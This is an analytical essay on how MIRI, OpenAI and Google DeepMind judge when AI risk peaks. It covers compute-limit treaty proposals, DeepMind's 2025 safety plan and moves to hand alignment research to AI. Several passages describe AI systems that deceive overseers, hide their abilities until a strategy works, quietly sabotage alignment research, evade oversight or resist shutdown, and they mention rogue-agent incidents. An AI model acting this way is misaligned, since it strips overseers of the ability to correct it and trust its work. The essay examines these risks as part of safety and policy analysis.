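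The break between these men and OpenAI also makes it harder to infer beliefs from changes of course. The inference works well when the same people make the decisions before and after. But a company's budget can also change because influence has moved from one person to another. Suppose one leader wants to give superintelligence 20% of the computing power, another wants to give it 2%, and the budget is an average weighted by their influence. With equal influence, they will settle on 11%. If the first leader's share of the influence falls to a tenth, the budget will fall to 3.8%, even though neither leader has changed their mind.

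Something like this may have happened at OpenAI after November 2023. But if the source who dated the shortage to the team's first months is right, the people who controlled the chips had never shared the priorities in the announcement. The promise would then reflect only what Sutskever and Leike believed research could achieve, and the budget only what their colleagues were willing to give up for it, so neither would show what OpenAI as a whole believed.

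Resignations also change an organization's apparent beliefs, because people who disagree with its direction are more likely to leave. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 OpenAI had also lost Collin Burns, the first author of the experiments on weak supervisors, as well as John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. Schulman and Wu had written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan with Leike, and Schulman followed him to Anthropic. All three had left by the time OpenAI published its 2025 statement, so the differences between the two documents may partly reflect who had left.

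## MIRI turns from research to a campaign for a halt, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, while OpenAI still had its Superalignment team, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained the decision in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

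As a fallback, MIRI wanted governments to prepare an "off switch", the laws and technical controls they would need to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

MIRI did not want to give up smarter-than-human AI forever, and Bourgon said that doing so would be an enormous tragedy. Soares had suggested that researchers spend the halt enhancing human intelligence or copying human brains into software. He and Yudkowsky thought people should leave alignment to the smarter humans or brain copies that resulted.

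### Less hope for research, more for politics

MIRI had always known that an international halt would be very hard to achieve, and until recently it had put more hope in alignment research. By 2024 it had lost much of that hope, and its efforts to persuade the public had gone better than expected.

The argument starts from the claim that researchers are very unlikely to solve alignment in time. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, and the mean was 14.6 because one person answered 52.

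MIRI's claim also depends on the field making little progress, since nine years might be long enough for a scientific breakthrough. MIRI thought most alignment researchers were either working on questions unrelated to the central difficulties or assuming those difficulties away. In the comments on the update, one reader objected that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had searched for the ether for decades before Einstein showed they did not need it, and the reader thought a similar change of concepts might solve alignment within ten years. The small number of attempts weakens the case for MIRI's pessimism, but the reader's examples are all searches that succeeded, so they don't show that a breakthrough is likely.

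A MIRI employee replying to comments was comfortable relying on this premise, and would have been "much less gung-ho about government intervention" without it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more plausible that developers could build world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. If so, there would be less time for research, but a halt would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can find a building full of chips more easily than they can detect research on algorithms.

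The other source of hope was the public's reaction. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and his article was the magazine's most-viewed page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

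This is weaker support than MIRI needed, because a senator risks little by listening to a warning, while halting a major industry would be very expensive. Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

### A change of method

All these reasons are about which strategies might work. MIRI still expected the catastrophe to come from losing control of smarter-than-human systems, as it had when it did theoretical research. The model in the first section shows how MIRI could change its strategy without changing its view of the danger.

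Suppose MIRI always estimated p, the share of risk that is early, at 10%. At first it thinks a unit of theoretical research removes 1% of late risk, or 0.9% of total risk, while a unit of campaigning removes 0.1% of total risk, so research is clearly better. Later it thinks research removes only 0.2% of late risk, or 0.18% of total risk, while campaigning removes 0.5%. It should now campaign, even though its estimate of p has not changed.

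The choice does reveal something about p, because MIRI also turned down work on early systems. In this example, if such work removed 4% of early risk, it would be better than campaigning at any p above 12.5%. But MIRI had a low opinion of most other safety research. If it thought work on early systems removed only 0.5% of early risk, campaigning would be at least as good at every value of p.

### Disagreement inside and outside MIRI

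Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in the update's notes. She agreed that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for effective regulation, but thought its longer-term strength was research. She wanted it to develop safety standards and technical arguments that would persuade regulators, government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies. She expected more from influencing those companies and building a scientific consensus than from major regulation in the next one to three years. Her forecast has held up so far, since MIRI was still campaigning for a halt in November 2026.

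The reader who had cited Einstein feared that hopelessness would discourage people from trying to solve alignment. Another reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and only dissuade people from technical research. Discouraging research would do little harm if MIRI's first premise is right and research can't succeed in time, but it would be a serious mistake if a few original thinkers could solve the problem.

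According to a further comment, MIRI would risk its reputation by telling everyone that alignment was extremely hard. If alignment then appeared to go well for a few years, people might stop believing MIRI's other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. The employee replied that MIRI should say what it believed and lose credibility if it was wrong. The worry had become more pressing by 2026 because Anthropic's alignment researchers considered current models fairly well aligned, though they too expected the hard part to come later.

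### New staff and uncertain money

In April 2024, MIRI announced a Technical Governance Team to work on the technical side of regulation. Stewart wrote in the newsletter announcement that the team consisted of Thiergart and Peter Barnett and hoped to have five to eight members by the end of the year. It would look for weaknesses in companies' safety policies, propose alternative standards and answer governments' requests for advice, which was close to the work Thiergart had asked for.

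MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy on 29 May that aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It believed that nothing less would prevent extinction. Many other organizations were already seeking compromises, so MIRI decided to be blunt. It feared that ordinary political bargaining would weaken strong laws until they were useless. It wanted to reach policymakers, their advisers and their constituents, while continuing to debate technical experts who could find flaws in its arguments.

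MIRI chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, partly because other groups were better at it. It also thought that nobody could really demonstrate the abilities that worried it most, and that "by the time they can, it will be too late". This second reason is better evidence of when MIRI expects the danger, because someone who mainly feared systems only slightly better than current ones would probably expect demonstrations to be more useful.

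By December 2025 MIRI had scaled back alignment research and was supporting only "a small amount" in-house, according to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. About seven people, including Soares and Yudkowsky, were working full-time on communications. The 2026 budget allowed about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations, and most of the research money was for governance.

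In December 2024, MIRI wrote that it did not know how many of the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for communications and policy work. It had $16 million in reserve, enough for about two years. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to end the year with $10 million. It then held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

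MIRI gave up work it had done for two decades to take up work it admitted it was fairly new to, and it risked losing donors, so skill and income are poor explanations for the change of strategy. Its inexperience also makes the campaign's value hard to estimate. When donors asked for evidence that the plans would work, an employee replied in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that MIRI's past offered few useful comparisons, because it intended to try things it had never tried.

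### The book

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, everyone on Earth will die, but they believe people can still prevent this.

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Ben Bernanke were among those who endorsed it. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and in January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*). MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect, and said that world leaders were still a long way from coordinating a response.

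### Where the halt would stop AI

A halt needs a precise limit, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposed one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would limit the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model.

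| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers need approval and must accept monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |

Countries would also have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 16 of them ran continuously at half that speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks and the threshold for the ban in about four years.

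The ban would apply to models smaller than many that already exist. GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 needed. Some other proposals are less strict. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Miotti and Wasil that also sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but would let an international consortium build models above it.

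People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialized AI for uses like medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. MIRI evidently did not think the general-purpose models of 2025 were likely to cause human extinction.

Scher and colleagues wrote that AGI "itself poses significant risks", but that their main aim was to prevent superintelligence, because a misaligned one would be an irreversible threat. They wanted the halt to begin before anyone built an AGI that could automate AI research, since one might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls extinction the default result of superintelligence.

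The halt would therefore come before early transformative AI, although MIRI places most of the danger after that stage. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous system, and because algorithms keep improving. Each year, developers need only about a third as much computation as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To give the same protection, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to less than one, and governments would have to monitor ordinary computers. This is why the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

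The conditions for ending the halt are better evidence of when MIRI expects risk to peak than the limit itself, since people who mainly feared the first human-level systems would also want to stop before anyone built them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments wait until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and experts agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Someone who thought the risk would peak early might be willing to resume once developers could make human-level systems safe. The evidence isn't conclusive, because leaders could also extend the halt under the draft over unemployment, misuse or the concentration of power.

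How separate the two dangers are depends on how quickly one kind of system leads to the other. A commenter on *The Problem* objected that MIRI's argument relies heavily on capabilities rising very fast. The commenter thought that if people had three years to work with near-human AGI before it became obviously superintelligent, it would be much harder to say whether AI was likely to take over. Developers might use those years to improve their safeguards, or they might deploy the systems widely and face more danger early on. Scher and colleagues allow for a gap of up to a few years but do not think anyone should rely on using it well.

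### Objections to a halt

The obvious objection to a halt is that governments will not agree to one. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so in 2025, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. MIRI adds that policies often lack political support until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it. Some policies do gain support this way, but many others never gain enough, so this is weak evidence that a halt will.

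MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips at home. They would then tell each other about major training runs in advance, test ways to check compliance and negotiate limits. Even if they never agreed to a halt, the early steps would give them much of the off switch that MIRI proposed in 2024.

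A halt would also have to cover nearly everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries stopped, another developer would catch up in perhaps two years. The draft relies on the fact that few companies make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them with machines from ASML. Inspectors would track new chips and search for existing ones, and countries could impose sanctions on anyone who broke the rules.

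As a last resort, the treaty would permit limited cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that states might attack such a facility anyway if they felt threatened, and that clear rules and inspections would make this less likely. But the threat of attack could also cause a war if intelligence agencies misjudged what a facility was doing. Scher and colleagues concede that a secret project might survive, and that leaders might then consider abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

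Scher and colleagues argue against waiting to halt AI development until it becomes more dangerous, because nobody can reliably predict when that will happen. Once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as limit training. By then, more chips will have spread around the world, and some may be in secret government facilities. This is a strong argument for preparing early, but a company that expects its safety methods to improve would object that stopping early prevents anyone from testing those methods on more capable systems.

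The companies' main alternative is to have AI do alignment research, as OpenAI planned in 2023. Scher and colleagues agree that this might work if developers were far more careful, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. Like Yudkowsky in 2022, they worry that a system capable enough to solve the problem would be too dangerous to create. Even the early systems would have to be aligned or safe to use despite being misaligned, and they consider both unlikely. This is the clearest evidence that MIRI also sees danger in early transformative AI.

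Critics also fear that governments would use chip monitoring and research bans to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that the current path is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. This reply should persuade people who think alignment is achievable, but they have less reason to want a halt. MIRI itself thinks that whoever builds a superintelligence is far more likely to die than to gain such power. MIRI's stronger answer is that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify accepting some risk of government abuse.

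### MIRI's position at the end of 2026

By autumn 2026, MIRI had a more receptive audience. In *Meeting the moment*, MIRI pointed to a series of rogue AI incidents and to calls by AI executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry-wide slowdown. In MIRI's latest policy statement, Aaron Scher acknowledges that people in the policy world have only recently learned of the danger from superintelligence. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed the statement on MIRI's behalf. MIRI's objective had not changed. In August, it stated on its home page that human survival depends on delaying superintelligence "for as long as necessary".

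In October, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 50%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*. He said he did not think it was inevitable, and that governments should stop companies from training general-purpose AI. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares had not paid into his retirement account for ten years. He gave up future income because of his forecast, which is a small example of revealed belief. It shows that he expects a catastrophe soon, but not which level of AI he expects to cause it. If he thinks superintelligence will follow AGI within a year or two, early and late danger both fall well before his retirement.

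Short timelines also create a problem for MIRI's campaign. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests early 2028 as a median date for superintelligence if nobody slows development, and expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. He argues that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, only a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months can prevent catastrophe. He would therefore focus on persuading AI companies and lobbying California's government, and would lobby the federal government if there were an incident about ten times as severe as the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

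Two rival powers negotiating a treaty in stages would probably take longer than a year. If Jurkovic is right, governments may also miss the point when MIRI's draft works best, because models that can automate much of AI research will already exist. Governments would then have to combine limits on training with the more invasive controls on running models that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

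## Google DeepMind plans for the next few steps in capability, 2025

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. The plan relied on the view of progress that OpenAI had described a month earlier, in which AGI is one point in a series. Shah and colleagues proposed methods for the next few steps in capability and postponed work on later dangers. They also stated the assumptions that made waiting reasonable, so outsiders can compare them with what has happened since.

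### What the plan covers

The plan covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is roughly the level of early transformative AI. Samuel Albanie, who worked mainly on the plan's assumptions, explained "skilled" in Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. For example, a system's written English would have to match the best 1% of literate, fluent adults, which is much harder than beating 99% of everyone.

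Shah and colleagues chose the level as an illustration. They did not think anyone could name one level at which all the dangers would appear, because different dangers depend on different abilities. But they noted that the researchers who defined this level expected many of the most severe risks to emerge there. That expectation concerns where severe risk begins, and the risk could keep rising long afterwards.

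For ordinary harms, DeepMind recommends an approach much like OpenAI's iterative deployment. This approach is unsuitable for an event that could significantly harm humanity, because waiting to observe one would be too dangerous. Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. But precautions against a danger nobody has seen may be useless or even harmful. DeepMind's compromise is to work on dangers that could come from abilities it can foresee, and to leave other dangers until it knows more about how the abilities behind them would arise.

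| Subject | What the plan covers | What it leaves for later |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities beyond human level | Skills and concepts moderately beyond those of the overseer | The novel risks of superintelligence |
| Unintended goals | Goal misgeneralization, where a system in a new situation turns out to pursue a different goal from the one it seemed to have | Goal drift, where a system's goals change because of what it learns or works out while in use |
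| AI that improves AI | AI doing the kinds of research that people do | AI editing its own internal numbers |

The plan therefore covers some superhuman systems. Shah and colleagues thought people could use AI's help to supervise a system moderately more capable than themselves, even if the same methods would fail on a superintelligence.

### Five assumptions

The first assumption is that developers will keep building AI much as they do now, by combining more computing power and data with better algorithms for learning and search. The plan therefore concentrates on giving AI systems good feedback during training. If progress stalls, much of this work will lose its relevance, but the danger will also fade. If an entirely different kind of AI replaces today's, DeepMind will have to rethink the plan.

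The second assumption is that AI will keep improving after it reaches human level. In chess, the best program in 2024 was rated 3643, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. With that gap, the program should win about 98.8% of the available points. People will find it hard to supervise systems that far ahead of them, so the plan uses AI to help with oversight.

Shah and colleagues also assume that nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but that it could plausibly be by 2030. They wanted an "anytime" approach, made of methods that developers can add to their current training at short notice, so they left out slower research such as agent foundations, MIRI's former field, though they thought it worth funding. Researchers can therefore prefer practical methods because powerful AI might arrive soon, and may still expect misalignment risk to peak late.

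The remaining two assumptions are that AI may speed up its own development and that its abilities will still grow without large jumps. The plan depends on both, though they seem to conflict.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Better AI can do more AI research, which leads to better AI. Whether this loop runs away depends on how fast the extra research effort grows compared with how fast new improvements become harder to find. Shah and colleagues use a model from growth economics:

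growth rate of A = θ · I^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. A higher λ means extra effort speeds up progress more, and a higher β means the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research.

Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed amount of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient can do twice as much research, so I = c·A, and the formula becomes

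growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, then λ is greater than β and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

If β is 1 and r is 1.2, the growth rate rises by about 15% each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. Economists call this hyperbolic, or runaway, growth, though no real technology could double infinitely many times. With the same β and an r of 0.83, the growth rate falls by about 11% with each doubling.

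Erdil and colleagues (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite, estimated the 0.83 figure for computer chess, the field with the best data. Its standard error is 0.15, so the true value could easily be above 1. In four other areas, including computer vision, the typical estimate was above 1, but the data were too poor for the difference from 1 to be statistically significant.

The model also leaves out computing power. Researchers need it to run experiments, in addition to needing ideas, which would make growth slower than the model predicts. But the amount of computing power will probably increase, which would make growth faster. Shah and colleagues concluded only that runaway growth was plausible enough to prepare for.

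If AI that can do research speeds up progress, human safety researchers will not keep up, so Shah and colleagues expected AI to eventually do the vast majority of the intellectual work on safety. They called the transition "a period of elevated risk" because progress would be fast and people would have little time to make decisions. The transition would begin with AI that can do research, so this is some evidence that DeepMind's researchers saw serious danger in early transformative AI. They did not compare this danger with the danger from later systems.

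### How large a surprise the plan can tolerate

The last assumption, approximate continuity, is that general abilities do not jump when computing power and research effort rise gradually. It does not limit how much AI can improve in a month, so it allows ten years' worth of progress in that time if AI systems do ten years' worth of research.

Like OpenAI, DeepMind relies on continuity to learn from each generation of AI before the next. Continuity also means that its methods don't have to work on arbitrarily capable systems. Shah and colleagues can accept some sudden improvements, on three conditions:

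- They are not too large. A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.
- They are not too frequent. Developers can respond to an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but they can't do so all the time.
- They are not too general. If a model suddenly improves at one thing, its other weaknesses will probably still prevent it from carrying out a dangerous plan.

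No numbers accompany these conditions, so it is hard to say what event would violate them.

The evidence for continuous progress is better for broad measures of ability than for narrow ones. Owen (2024), whom Shah and colleagues cite, found that researchers could predict scores on two broad benchmarks for models trained with ten times as much computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is accurate enough to rule out a leap from incompetence to mastery, but models could still be more capable than predicted. Abrupt gains are more common on individual tasks, though Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which performance rose from chance level to above 90% in one step, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems. The two cases they describe involved roughly a tenfold increase in computing power.

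Some apparent jumps may come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a task requires 50 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed about 61% of the time, and at 99.9% about 95%. Steady improvement on individual steps will therefore look like a sudden leap to someone who counts only completed tasks.

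Shah and colleagues admit that this explanation may not help them, because people often care about the completed task. The example also gives them less reason to be reassured that dangerous plans are complex and need reliable performance, because reliability over many steps can appear quickly while the underlying skills improve slowly.

### Why only an aligned model can be trusted with the next one

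DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend. This requires scalable oversight, which DeepMind calls amplified oversight, and training on a wide enough range of situations that the model also behaves well in new ones. The second is for cases where that training has failed. DeepMind would treat the model like an untrusted employee, restricting its access and monitoring its actions.

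The plan addresses superintelligence mainly through what Shah and colleagues call bootstrapping, a chain of hand-offs like the one in Leike's plan. They expect that if anyone builds a superintelligence, automated researchers may already have made human researchers obsolete, and would align each new system better than people could.

Only the first line of defence, aligning the model itself, makes it possible to rely on a model to align its successor. An aligned model "will 'try its best'" at this. Tight controls might prevent a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they don't make it do good research. Alignment research is also new work that people may find hard to check, so a misaligned model could sabotage it unnoticed more easily than it could, say, copy itself to an outside computer.

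If safeguards prevent misaligned models from causing an early catastrophe, the world could still be badly prepared for the late stage, because it would not have gained any AI researchers it could trust. In the first section's terms, safeguards reduce early risk but add little to s, the fraction of late risk that early work removes.

This makes DeepMind's interest in the second line of defence weak evidence that it cares about early systems as more than a way to align later ones, since it would otherwise have less use for that defence. The evidence is weak because the defence also protects against ordinary accidents and embarrassing failures, which any company would want to avoid.

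### A bet on warning

Shah and colleagues defer work on the risks of superintelligence because they expect the abilities behind any risk they defer today to become visible before that risk materializes. This would leave time to develop safeguards, provided that safety research speeds up along with everything else. Their reasoning does not depend on when the risk peaks.

A small extension of the first section's model shows what this reveals. Suppose a unit of work on superintelligence removes 1% of late risk if researchers do it now, and 4% if they wait until they can see what such systems will be like. Let w be the chance that they will see this early enough to act. Waiting is better when

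w × 4% > 1%

which means when w is above 25%. The share of risk that is early, p, does not appear in the formula. Someone who thought nine tenths of the danger came from superintelligence could wait on these grounds, and so could someone who thought almost none of it did.

The deferral is therefore evidence that DeepMind's researchers expect warning, and it is compatible with a late peak. MIRI expects researchers to learn too little about stronger systems from weaker ones, so it would put w much lower.

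### Is continuity a safe assumption?

In *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised DeepMind for publishing its reasoning but called the continuity assumption "scary as all hell". He thought GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been fairly abrupt improvements, at least from outside the lab. He expected more abrupt improvements, with much larger effects on society, once AI began to speed up AI research.

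He also doubted that smooth growth in ability would produce smooth changes in behaviour. An AI system might change its behaviour abruptly once a new strategy becomes workable. For example, a system slightly too weak to deceive its overseers has good reason not to try yet. Shah and colleagues had considered such thresholds and called them the most compelling argument against continuity, but replied that other technologies also have thresholds and still rarely progress in jumps. This is a reasonable answer about ability, but an AI system, unlike other technologies, could choose when to reveal what it can do.

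Mowshowitz accepted that DeepMind should plan mostly for gradual progress, but complained that it had no proper plan for the alternative. If one of its experiments produced a sudden leap in capability, somebody would need the authority to raise the alarm, everyone would have to know what would happen next, and there would be great pressure to do nothing. He wanted companies to make firm commitments in advance.

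Albanie defended the assumption in his conversation with Filan soon after the plan came out, though he was not replying to Mowshowitz. Filan wondered how people could learn from each generation of AI if the generations came very quickly. He suggested that DeepMind's staff might manage to devise new safeguards every three days, but would then have to do it every day and a half.

Albanie answered that developers would track how much research AI was doing and keep checking how far ahead their safeguards would hold. They would check more often as progress sped up. If they could not make a strong case that continuing was safe, they would have to stop. He agreed that AI would have to do much of the safety research if progress accelerated, and called this "a fairly foundational component". The plan would then become primarily a plan to automate safety research.

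This answers the objection about speed, provided the company actually stops. It does less to answer Mowshowitz's other objections. Frequent checks won't help much if a system's behaviour changes between checks, and Albanie did not say who would order the halt or what would prevent a competitor from continuing.

### Goal drift after the benchmarks of 2026

Two of the plan's premises look different after a year and a half. The first concerns goal drift. A language model can learn from the text in its context without any change to its weights. If it became very good at this, it might revise its concepts of the world, and its goals might change as a result. For example, a model whose goal is to respect people's wishes could reason its way to a new idea of what a wish is. Safety training would offer little protection, because the change would happen after training had ended.

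Shah and colleagues deferred this danger because they thought AI was far too weak at such learning. Part of their evidence was ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that require working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, which people find easy and AI systems found hard. They also argued that current models sacrifice the ability to reason in long chains so that they can be trained efficiently. They wanted researchers to keep measuring AI's ability to learn in order to notice when goal drift became more plausible.

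Scores on two newer versions, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, have since risen steeply. People can solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

AI's weakness on ARC-AGI is therefore no longer a good reason to postpone work on goal drift. Mowshowitz suspected in 2025 that DeepMind was already wrong to consider the problem distant. But the scores do not show that any model's goals have drifted. The benchmark doesn't measure goals, and learning the rules of an unfamiliar game is much easier than rebuilding one's picture of the world. The results also depend on the software around the model. Using OpenAI's features for managing its memory of the task, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same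 day.

The steep rise is weak evidence against continuity, because it happened on one benchmark and passed through an intermediate score. Going from 0 to 100% on one of 20 equally weighted tests would raise a model's average by only five percentage points.

Broad measures are a better test, and the best known of them, the Capabilities Index from the research institute Epoch AI, has stayed near its trend. The index combines many benchmarks. Its highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024. If general ability had leapt forward in 2026, the index should have risen well above that trend.

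However, the index plots ability against time, while DeepMind's assumption is about ability relative to computing power and research effort, so the index doesn't test the assumption directly. If those inputs had slowed down, the index could stay steady despite a jump in ability relative to them. It could also miss a sudden gain in a dangerous ability that its benchmarks don't measure, such as evading oversight. And a trend that has held so far is weak evidence of what will happen if AI takes over most AI research.

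Paul Christiano thinks this will happen soon. Shah and colleagues cite his 2018 survey, in which he found the arguments for sudden jumps weak. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. He may still expect progress to be continuous, since ability can keep pace with research effort while both rise quickly. But if he is right, w will fall, because even a clear warning is of little use without time to act on it.

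### What DeepMind has revised since

DeepMind does not seem to have replaced the 2025 plan. In February 2026, Google's annual report on responsible AI still cited the assumption that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030, according to PC Gamer's *'There is no finish line in responsible AI'* (2026). But DeepMind has revised its Frontier Safety Framework, the rules it uses to test new models and decide what safeguards they need. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counted four editions in 23 months. The latest, version 3.1 from April 2026, still refers to the 2025 plan for its safeguards against misalignment.

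The edition in force when the plan came out already included an exploratory section on deceptive alignment (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). In September 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced firmer rules for misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. DeepMind also began to require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before large-scale internal use of its most advanced research models. Previously it had required one only before public release. The change matters because a model that automates AI research could do a great deal of damage before it is released.

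Version 3.1 combined misalignment and AI research into one category with three thresholds, which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as follows.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What DeepMind says about the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth and situational awareness | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, nobody can rule out that it will seriously undermine human control | Misalignment risks "may begin to arise" |
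| Research acceleration | Make AI progress substantially faster than it has been historically | Risks may become severe |
| Research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI's capabilities, at about the same cost | Risks may become severe |

This is the clearest public indication of where DeepMind expects severe misalignment risk to start. The last threshold is close to early transformative AI, and the other two could come sooner. But the framework has no threshold for anything more capable, so it doesn't show whether DeepMind expects the risk to fall or rise after that. It recommends very strong security at the last threshold because someone who stole such a model could quickly use it to reach much more powerful, possibly superhuman, capabilities.

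The framework does not require DeepMind to stop development if it cannot show that continuing is safe, although Albanie says the company would. Once a model reaches one of the two research thresholds, Google DeepMind must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model or using it in high-risk ways internally. The rule explicitly excludes further development, for which the only requirement is adequate security. DeepMind could therefore keep training a model that it considered too dangerous to use, though it might well choose to stop. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the new edition an improvement but says it still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to anyone else.

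About 90 specialists who assess the risks of Gemini models were to move from DeepMind to Google's public policy and government relations division in September 2026, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Their work includes chemical, biological and nuclear threats, so the move is better evidence of how Google organizes its testing than of when it expects misalignment to be most dangerous.

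DeepMind's leaders still talk as if there will be warning signs before serious danger. In October 2026, its co-founder Demis Hassabis called the year's hacking incidents involving AI agents "early warning shots", according to The News' *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He said current systems were not powerful enough to cause major damage, but bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. A week earlier, Google had withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Hassabis's remarks and Google's decision both fit a company that believes in releasing AI in stages and learning from small failures. They don't show whether it expects the largest failure to come from the next few systems or from much later ones.

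## Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to hand alignment research to AI, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Superalignment team had been preparing for a hand-off, when AI systems would do most of the work of aligning their successors. In September 2024, four months after OpenAI closed the team, an Anthropic researcher published his own plan for a hand-off. Google DeepMind included one in its 2025 plan, which called it bootstrapping. In 2026, OpenAI reported progress toward a new kind of automated researcher.

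A company that plans to hand alignment research to AI treats early transformative AI as the decisive stage, because those systems have to work out how to align superintelligence before anyone builds it. If they fail, any catastrophe may not come until later.

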